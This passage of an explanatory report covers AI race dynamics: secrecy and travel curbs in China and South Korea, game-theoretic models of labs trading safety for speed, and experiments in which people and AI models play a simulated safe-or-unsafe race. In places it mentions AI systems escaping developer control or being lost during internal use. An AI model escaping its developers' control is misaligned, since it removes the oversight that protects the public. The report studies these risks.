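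The draft catalogue's ban on exporting agents for defence and core government systems suggests that Beijing expects China to have such agents, if it doesn't already. But this is not evidence of a hidden frontier model, because an army can use an ordinary commercial model to plan its logistics.

### South Korea

The South Korean evidence looks very different because most of it comes from named officials. The government has run its model contest in public. The ministry's poor records make the frontier programme harder to scrutinise, but keeping poor records is different from deciding to classify the programme.

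The clearest case of restricted access is the planned cybersecurity model. Public bodies would use it first, before the end of 2026, and the government would then consider giving private companies access late in the year or early in 2027, according to The Korea Times. This resembles Glasswing on a small scale. The order makes sense because a tool that finds flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. But private companies, which run many of the systems that attackers would target, would have to wait for access.

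Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon was making a prediction about other governments, not arguing for secrecy, when he said the best models are "almost like nuclear weapons." He made the remark at a press conference while seeking public money, which suggests he was not starting a secret project.

South Korea does control some technology exports. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, argues that China's catalogue is normal because countries including South Korea regularly impose such controls. The comparison is fair for export controls, which are common, but a rule that a researcher's children need permission to go abroad is much more intrusive.

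The Korean government's plan to take shares in the frontier project may influence how open the model is. Releasing the weights for free would make it harder to earn a profit, because customers could run the model without paying its developer. But if Korean companies and laboratories could download the model, they would depend less on foreign suppliers, which is the programme's main purpose. The government could compromise by publishing a smaller version, or by giving the weights only to Korean institutions.

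None of this rules out a classified project, but the public programmes are not evidence of one. Korea's shortage of chips makes a second, hidden effort at the frontier unlikely.

### What secrecy costs

The travel curbs could damage the industry they are supposed to protect. Bloomberg warned in May that companies may struggle to recruit and keep researchers, and that ambitious engineers may leave China early in their careers, before they are important enough for officials to stop them. The curbs also give Chinese researchers in California a reason to stay there. China would then keep more of its established experts but lose some of the people who might have replaced them. Nobody has yet measured this effect, and the curbs are too recent for a change in migration to be visible.

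Collaboration suffers even if nobody emigrates. Researchers learn from informal conversations at conferences, including about unpublished methods that failed. A foreign laboratory may also avoid a joint project if its Chinese partner can't be sure of travelling to the next meeting or sharing the resulting model. These problems are serious for scientific AI, where China, as E Weinan warned, already has too few people who know both AI and the science.

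Closed models are also harder to check. Because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, foreign testers can run the models on their own machines, repeat an experiment and examine how a safeguard fails. The draft would still let foreigners use covered models through a website, but the developer could then watch the tests and change the model between them. Researchers may also be unable to reproduce a paper's results if the model it depends on later changes or disappears.

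Secrecy also forces rivals to guess at each other's capabilities. An American official who can't tell whether China has a secret model may think it safer to assume it does and demand faster development at home. Chinese officials can reason the same way about the much stronger models that American companies keep private. According to Reuters' sources, they already worry that Washington will use Mythos against China, and this has made them more eager to protect Chinese models. Each side's precautions can then look like preparations to the other. Theorists have built formal models of how hidden capability affects a race.

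Some secrecy is still justified. Publishing a tool that writes working cyberattacks would harm people in every country, and neither government would make itself safer by doing so. But a government can withhold the dangerous parts of a model, such as its weights, and still disclose that the model exists, how capable it is, who has tested it and what safeguards it has. The travel curbs make it harder for the researchers who could explain these things to meet their foreign colleagues.

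## What formal models say about racing and safety

Formal models explain how developers who all fear a disaster can still race towards one. Each model simplifies the race to a few equations that determine what self-interested competitors would do. The conclusions follow from the assumptions, but the assumptions may be wrong, and nobody can yet measure most of the models' inputs.

### Trading safety for speed

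Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

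The winner's safety level, s, is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Teams' capabilities range from 0 to μ, so μ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score, which rarely changes the winner when μ is 10 but often does when μ is 0.5.

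Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2.

- **Nobody knows any capability, even their own.** Both teams choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/2. Winning instead of losing is worth s to it, so it gains εs/2. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/2. The cost exceeds the gain whenever s is below 1, so both teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.
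- **Each team knows only its own capability.** It chooses s = c/2, so strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble. The average risk of disaster is 33%.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The leader sets s equal to the gap between them, or to 1 if the gap is larger than 1. The average risk is 42%.

Knowing a rival's capability can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and the other team 1.2. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the other team 0.6. The leader wins by 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25% risk of disaster. If the capabilities are public, the weaker team knows it is close and can threaten to drop all its precautions, which would raise its score to 1.2. To stay ahead, the leader must cut its safety level to 0.3, which raises the risk to 70%.

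Making capabilities public reduces the risk if the teams are far apart. If the weaker team's capability is 0.4, the leader can take full precautions and still win, so the risk falls from 25% to zero. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the harm that publicity does in close races outweighs this benefit on average. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the benefit is larger, and the formulas give a risk of 67% with public capabilities and 78% with private ones.

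More teams usually make the race more dangerous. These are the risks for e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

There is an exception when capabilities are private and matter a great deal. If μ = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

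In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could defend modeling teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, since nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build. Developers now test their models constantly, so the choice is mostly between the model's other two cases, in which teams know only their own capability or know every team's.

### Races that luck can decide

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. State i beats state j with probability

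e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that leads by 0.5 wins 73% of the time if m = 2 and 99% of the time if m = 10.

This changes the conclusion about information. In the main example, public capabilities are safer than private ones when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Two states that know they are equally capable have a strong reason to cut corners if the slightest lead decides the race, but much less reason if luck will probably decide it. When capabilities are private, a weak state keeps taking risks because it doesn't know how far behind it is.

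Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can be dangerous. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans rushed to catch up. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. But the United States built most of its missiles after it knew it was ahead, reaching more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance may explain why the race started but not why it continued.

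They expect m to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so a small lead in research meant little. By 1942, the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing capabilities would be safer early in the race and more dangerous near its end. But nobody has measured m for AI, and people who disagree about how close the end is will also disagree about which advice applies.

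The risk also grows if the losers of the race can cause disasters. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions, while its rival's carelessness can still ruin both of them, so both take fewer. This assumption is closer to AI, where several companies run powerful models at the same time.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a moderately hostile laggard, or a weak one, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the broader result as follows: a larger gap between leader and laggard lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. American chip controls that widen the gap could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much China fears losing.

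### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Competitors in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies two firms that can change speed at any moment. Each firm's capability A grows at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold X, which stands for the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 that the firms can't influence.

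The danger depends on D, the distance by which the more capable firm exceeds the threshold. There is no danger if D is zero or less. Above the threshold, the hazard (the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has occurred yet) stays constant or rises as D grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, firm i earns e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), so its profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. In the model, α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

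Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing, which means keeping capability in line with safety. The result depends on the "effective hazard", a single number that summarises the danger of racing from the threshold.

| Effective hazard | Racing can last | Pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two limits | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and when the hazard is lower than that, racing is worth the risk to them. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it loses the benefit of its own progress while its rival keeps advancing. When the hazard is between these two limits, each firm will race or pace according to what it expects its rival to do.

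One example uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. Relative to their initial profit, two firms that start level on the safety threshold would each earn 0.400 by pacing forever and 0.345 by racing forever, so both would be 16% better off pacing.

But neither firm can secure that result alone. Suppose one firm has a small lead and slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.340, compared with the 0.345 it would have earned by racing all along. That 1.5% loss is enough to keep both firms racing. In this range, the firms could stay safe without a government changing their profits if they had a reason to trust each other.

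Higher danger, faster safety progress and more patient firms make pacing easier, while a late start makes it harder. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, a leader may prefer to race forever, because pacing would mean giving up a lot of growth and remaining in danger for a long time while safety caught up.

### Why hidden capability makes pausing harder

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm deploys a capability after a lag L, which represents the time that developers hold back finished models. Its rival first sees the capability when it is deployed, so a firm that breaks an informal pacing arrangement can race for the whole lag before the rival reacts. This gives the firm a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing too.

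With the numbers from the last example and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing is still worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.345 without a lag, so each firm prefers pacing. The value of cheating rises with the lag and reaches 0.400 at a lag of about 0.61 units of time. With any longer lag, each firm would rather cheat, and pacing breaks down. These units don't correspond to months, so the result can't show whether a three-month delay in releasing a model is too long.

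The lag matters only when the hazard is intermediate. The firms race when the hazard is low, even without secrets, and they can keep pacing when it is high enough, however long the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, follow their internal research.

This version of the model assumes that a capability creates danger only after deployment, so an AI system that nobody outside the company has seen can't cause a disaster. This assumption makes secret development look safer than it is. If a company could lose control of a system during internal use, secrecy would have a second drawback that the equations leave out.

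An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the profit from another step just balances the danger. For example, they stop by the time another month of development would raise profits by 2% and carry a 2% chance of disaster, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If the firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes a disaster certain.

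Trust matters as well, because each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster, and when it is high, two rational firms almost always stop in time. At levels in between, either outcome is possible, and better monitoring can make things worse. A firm that can quickly find out that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring solves this problem, because a firm that stops first then knows its rival will follow almost at once.

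### The number of companies

More competitors usually make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total is split among more firms, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and catastrophe is more likely.

They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well stay in the race and hope to win. This would explain why some company leaders invest billions in AI while warning about it and asking for regulation, though a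 leader who exaggerated the danger would behave in much the same way.

In the model, giving each firm more money or compute always brings AGI forward. It can also make the race safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety. Above that number, it makes the race more dangerous. A limit on compute could therefore make the race more dangerous in a concentrated industry. The model also gives an argument for letting developers merge, which competition authorities would normally resist.

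A new public project can help if it puts safety before speed, partly because private firms then become more cautious too. South Korea's frontier programme is a public project, but the science ministry presents it as a way to catch up. By this reasoning, it would add to the pressure to race if it came close to the lead.

### Gan's model of the last stretch

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds dates and percentages to these ideas. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period. Three American labs each decide what share x of their compute to use for making models more capable. They use 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

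The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S),

where F′ is the speed at which capability grows and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability at all, and k(F) × F′ is the danger of moving quickly to stronger models that nobody understands yet. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would otherwise have been.

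A lab that slows down has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level, exposed to its risks. If safety research produced no new knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the danger.

A lab that cuts its research arrives later, but by less than one might expect. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a lab needs four times the compute to double its speed. Research capacity then doubles every 12 months. If a lab that spends 50% of its compute on research finishes in 18 months, one that spends a share x finishes after T months, where

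2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50%/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

Suppose the lab cuts its research share from 50% to 25%. The term in the last bracket is 2.83 − 1 = 1.83. The square root of 50/25 is 1.41, so the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83 = 3.59. Since 3.59 is 2 to the power of 1.84, T is 12 × 1.84, or 22.1 months. Halving the research share delays arrival by only about four months because the slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

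Labs race because arriving early improves their chance of a commercial prize. Lab n wins with probability

e^(−κTₙ) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all the labs),

where κ measures how much a head start matters. Gan uses κ = 0.075 per month, so a lab that is a year ahead has 2.5 times the odds of a given rival. Against two rivals who are level with each other, it wins 55% of the time instead of 33%.

A disaster at one lab destroys the value of all three. A lab that arrives one month later loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and another 2.5% because its chance of winning the prize falls. It will accept the delay only if its own survival chances improve by at least 2.75%. But its research causes a third of the industry's hazard, so slowing down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three labs could remove together. Without a common rule, a lab would therefore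 do its part in a month's industry-wide delay only if the whole delay cut the cumulative hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together and their chances of winning the prize don't change, so a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
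| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The chance of catastrophe under a common rule falls further, to 4.1%, if every lab also spends 25% of its compute on safety. Racing labs with the same safety budget would still face a 53.6% chance, because they would respond to the lower danger by raising their research share to 75%. Gan therefore argues that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, will not slow the race.

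In Gan's model, one lab can achieve little alone. If it cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about unilateral commitments because they expect rivals to slow down in response. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of a lab's value. With Gan's numbers, they don't react to a very small cut and only partly follow a large one.

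### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took, along with the number of labs, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, and chose κ so that racing labs would want to spend exactly that share. The model therefore assumes how fast labs will race rather than predicting it. From that speed, it calculates how strong the competition must be, and then what would happen under a common rule.

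The results are sensitive to κ, which represents how much a head start matters and which nobody has measured. If a head start mattered half as much, racing labs in the model would spend only 8% of their compute on research and face a 49% chance of catastrophe.

Gan's estimate of how much the prize contributes to the danger also depends on the order in which the causes of the danger are removed. Removing the competition for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If the labs already take full account of the danger they create for each other, removing the prize closes only 39% of the original gap. The average is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The two causes multiply each other, so it makes little sense to assign each an exact share of the danger.

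Gan reports several conditions under which the model breaks down:

- If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose a 50% research share. The danger is then so concentrated in time that hurrying through it becomes more attractive.
- If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, labs race faster than the assumed speed even without a prize.
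- If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the calculations find no stable outcome in which all the labs behave alike.

The second condition is a serious limitation, since Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers typically put the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%. Those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so a higher figure is reasonable here. But someone who thinks even a full-speed takeoff has only a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe can't use this version of the model to explain why labs race.

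The 69-month result needs even more caution. The model has no foreign developers, although the best Chinese models trail American ones by only months. It also leaves out the income that labs earn from customers during the takeoff, and it sets the loss from waiting at only 3% a year. Gan's calculations also assume that safety research is equally productive whichever models researchers can study. By Gan's formulas, labs under the common rule would take more than three and a half years to cover the first tenth of the capability scale. If safety researchers learn mainly from stronger models, they would learn little during much of that time.

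The 12-month limit is therefore a more realistic guide to what a rule could achieve. Even with Gan's favourable assumptions about safety research, it lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47% rather than 5.8%.

### Why the models disagree about openness

Across the models, a developer takes too much risk when it gains most of the benefit of speed and bears only part of the danger. A larger prize or greater enmity makes this worse. In every model that varies the number of competitors, having more of them usually does too. The results differ most on openness, partly because the word means different things in different models.

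| Model | What others learn | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Every team's capability | More danger when enmity is high |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The rival's capability | Less danger, unless small leads decide the race |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Unreleased capability | Pacing is easier to sustain |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the rival has stopped | Usually helps, but can backfire when trust is moderate |
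| Gan | All capability research, at once | Labs slow to the pace of a common rule |

Timing explains much of the conflict between the results of Armstrong and colleagues and those of Fudenberg and Koh. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how close the race is and then make one final choice, so they can use that information only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other. They can hold back as long as their rival does and race if it cheats, but only if they can see what it is doing.

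Both effects probably exist in AI. OpenAI started its effort on the Millennium problems after a rumour about a rival's success, which is how the teams in Armstrong's model would react to news of a close competitor. But companies make new decisions every few months and can react to each other, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. They also constantly compare their public models, so they can't keep those capabilities secret. They could still reveal how strong their unreleased models are. That would help most if they had already agreed to slow down. Without an agreement, a rival could learn from it how much faster it needs to go.

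Gan's open-source case goes further, because the labs share the research itself. Every lab publishes each finding immediately, so they all work from the same frontier and arrive together, and none can win the prize by hurrying. One lab's extra research also moves the whole industry forward, so its effect on everyone's arrival date grows in proportion to its effect on the shared danger. Each lab therefore weighs speed against danger as the whole industry would, and the labs choose the common rule's 0.06% even though no rule requires it.

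This result describes a situation that doesn't exist. Gan points out that even a short delay in publishing gives a lab a head start, that labs can keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Today's open-weight models are further from the ideal because the weights reveal only part of the research behind them. The formal model also assumes that all the danger comes from the labs. If outsiders could use the published research to build dangerous systems, openness would add a danger that the labs couldn't remove through their own restraint.

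In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which a leader shares some discoveries with a laggard, which gives up one kind of technology in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcement, but when the rewards of leadership are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two sides. It is more practical than full openness because the leader can choose which discoveries to share, but it would be hard to reconcile with American export controls.

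### States with different aims

In nearly all these models, the competitors want the same prize, but the United States, China and South Korea have different aims. A country that isn't trying to build superintelligence first might not speed up when its rival does.

Emery-Xu and colleagues allow states to differ in how much they would lose from a disaster, but both states in their model want to win the same race. They suggest that democracies care more about avoiding a disaster, and find that a careful state takes more risks against a careless rival than against another careful one.

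The models also treat disaster as an accident that hurts everyone. Rendall and colleagues worry about war as well, which could start if one state fears that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. The danger of war then depends on who leads and by how much, and slowing down might reassure one government but tempt another. They add that AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, and that tests of its capabilities are often imprecise. Two governments could see the same evidence and both believe they were ahead. The models, by contrast, assume that a competitor that observes its rival's capability always measures it correctly.

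The people in these models also calculate perfectly, an assumption researchers have begun to test in the laboratory. None of the models fully includes the public's gains and losses. Slower AI could delay new medicines, while a disaster would harm billions of people who own no part of an AI company. A pace that maximises the companies' joint profits could therefore be too slow or too fast for everyone else.

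### Safety that also sells

In most formal models of the race, spending on safety slows a developer down and brings it no benefit except a lower chance of disaster. But real customers pay for some kinds of safety. A hospital won't buy an AI system that makes up drug doses, and a software company won't keep using an agent that deletes its files, so work on these problems can help a developer win the race.

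Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market pressure gives companies a reason to prevent accidents that harm their own customers, but much less reason to prevent catastrophes that mainly harm other people. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a disaster that costs ten times its value is no worse for its shareholders than one that bankrupts it. Safety research also helps competitors who didn't pay for it. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an obvious interest in the paper's argument for compulsory insurance against catastrophes, but the distinction between the two kinds of harm doesn't depend on whether insurance is the solution.

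The formal models therefore exaggerate the conflict between speed and safety when safety means everyday reliability, because a careful developer may sell more. They fit better when the danger falls on outsiders, such as when an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. A company can quickly make its products more reliable while neglecting these dangers, so satisfied customers are poor evidence that competition hasn't weakened its precautions against catastrophe.

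## What experiments with people show

The formal models assume that competitors calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on what people do instead. Strangers recruited online were paid to compete in pairs in a simplified technology race. Economists had often studied risk-taking in contests, but rarely in a repeated race where a risky choice both speeds a player up and adds to the danger.

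### How the race works

Each participant plays a company and chooses between Safe and Unsafe development in every round, without knowing the rival's choice. Safe moves the company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half. Unsafe also pays better. If both players choose Safe, each earns 1 unit of the game's currency, worth two pence, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

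From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end wins 100 units, and a tie splits the prize. But a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who loses the race faces no setback and keeps the round earnings.

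Here is a five-round race with a maximum risk of 60%:

| Round | A chooses | B chooses | A earns | B earns | Steps so far (A–B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5–1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 3–2.5 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4–4 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 5–5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5–6 |

A wins by half a step. A chose Unsafe in three rounds out of five, so its risk of a setback is 3/5 × 60%, or 36%. A therefore has a 64% chance of keeping 108.4 units, which is worth 69.4 units on average, while B keeps 6.6.

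If A had chosen Safe in the last round, the players would have tied and each could have expected 43.3 units. If both had chosen Unsafe, they would also have tied, but with only 37.1 each. As in the formal models, both players would therefore prefer that both choose Safe in that round rather than Unsafe, yet each does better by choosing Unsafe whatever the other does.

### The predictions that failed

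Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, recording them and the planned analysis before collecting any data, but neither prediction came true.

After the first round, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. The researchers had expected safer play at 90%. They had also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices in the race. Before racing, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who picked the bolder gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

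The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and it chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. Lower risk may have caused this, but the group also took part later and had a larger share of South Africans (69%, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group). The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that accounted for participants' backgrounds and who had played whom.

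The rules partly explain why a high maximum risk didn't make people careful. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 27 each if the maximum risk is 60%, and 7 if it is 90%. Always choosing Unsafe is clearly a bad idea in the 90% group, but a single Unsafe choice carries a risk of 10%. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, that one choice wins the race and raises the expected payout from 59 units to 99. An Unsafe rate of 56% is harder to explain, because it would give a typical winner about an even chance of losing everything.

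The theory behind the experiment predicted a much sharper response to risk than people showed. It simulates a population in which players tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports its main predictions as 99% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The simulation matched people's behaviour best when Fernández Domingos and Han made its players respond only weakly to payoffs and often switch strategy at random. Models that assume perfectly rational developers may therefore exaggerate how much behaviour would change with the level of danger.

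### Following the rival

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices that 338 people had made from the second round on. They found that a player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had just done so. The odds were about 1.8 times as high (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607). A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have a 65% chance after the rival chose Unsafe.

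They also found that players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, which is the finding in the paper's title. A comparison of four of their statistical models shows that this result is much weaker.

| Model | Odds of Unsafe if the rival just chose it | Odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Full model with first-round choice | × 1.8 (p = 0.002) | × 0.74 (p = 0.048) |
| Full model without first-round choice | × 1.9 (p = 0.001) | × 0.79 (p = 0.113) |
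| Simpler model with first-round choice | × 2.3 (p < 0.001) | × 1.07 (not significant) |
| Preregistered type of model | × 1.3 (p = 0.057) | × 0.75 (p = 0.064) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if no real link existed. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. The link with a lead is significant in only one of the four models, and in the simpler model it is reversed. Even in the full model, a lead is associated with less Unsafe play only if the player chose Safe in the previous round. If the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, a lead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

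The link with the rival's last move has the same direction in all four models, but it is weaker in the last one because that model also accounts for each pair's general tendency towards Unsafe play. In that model, people also tended to switch back to Safe after choosing Unsafe themselves, a pattern that is barely visible in the other models.

These patterns are weaker evidence than a successful preregistered prediction would be. A researcher who explores data can try many comparisons, and about one in twenty will look significant even if there is no real effect. The rival's influence (p = 0.002) would survive a strict correction for 25 comparisons and is probably real, especially since people also copy each other in many other repeated games. The effect of falling behind (p = 0.048) would not survive a correction for two. It is plausible, because people in earlier contests often took more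 risks when they were unlikely to win, but this experiment adds little support for it.

Both patterns are also correlations. Each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far, so the previous round may not have caused it. Even the full model leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

### From a two-pence race to an AI company

The experiment can't show that competition makes people reckless, because everyone in it faced a rival under the same rules. Nobody played alone or for a smaller prize. Since Unsafe paid more in every round, some people would probably have chosen it without a rival.

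A player's Unsafe choices could also endanger only that player, whereas most formal models assume a shared disaster. The loser faced no risk, which could make second place attractive. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe. A player who does the same ties and can expect about 7 units in a nine-round race. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on stays half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units for certain.

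A global catastrophe would also harm the companies that lost the race. If others shared the damage, selfish players might take more risks, while considerate ones might take fewer. Finding out which effect is stronger would require a new experiment.

The participants were 28 years old on average and could earn a bonus of at most £5. An AI company has managers who disagree, investors, regulators and a reputation to protect, and its leaders may think about a decision for months. Those leaders could respond to a rival more cautiously than a stranger with two minutes to decide, or more aggressively, because billions of dollars are at stake. Researchers should look for the tendency to match a rival's risks in real companies, but they can't assume that a figure like 1.8 from this game applies there.

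### When AI models play the same race

Researchers have also had AI models play this race, which they can do thousands of times at little cost. Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, compared with 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

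People also varied more than GPT-5-nano. Software that grouped all the races by similar sequences of moves identified eleven common patterns. Human players produced all eleven, while nearly all of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly Safe patterns. A model that matched people's average behavior might still be a poor substitute for them, because a race between a bold player and a timid one goes differently from a race between two average players.

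It is also unclear whether a model understands the game it is playing. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, it recalled 97% of the rules correctly, but it worked out how a move would affect the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Telling it a different story about the same race changed its choices by up to 34 percentage points when the letter P stood for Safe and Q for Unsafe, but made no difference when the letters were swapped. Larger models may understand the race better, but a series of sensible-looking moves would not prove that they do.

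The AI version also allows races with three to five players. Pham and colleagues found no steady rise in Unsafe play with the number of players, although theory usually predicts more danger as competitors join. The effect of falling behind depended on the instructions. With no personality assigned, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When told to act as an executive who likes risk, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Since a sentence in the prompt can reverse the main result, this is more a warning about the method than evidence about companies.

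*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) puts AI agents into a repeated security dilemma, where they choose between attack and restraint. It records their private reasoning as well as their public messages, which could help researchers see why cooperation breaks down. The paper presents this as a proof of concept that can't replace experiments with people.

### Role-playing the race

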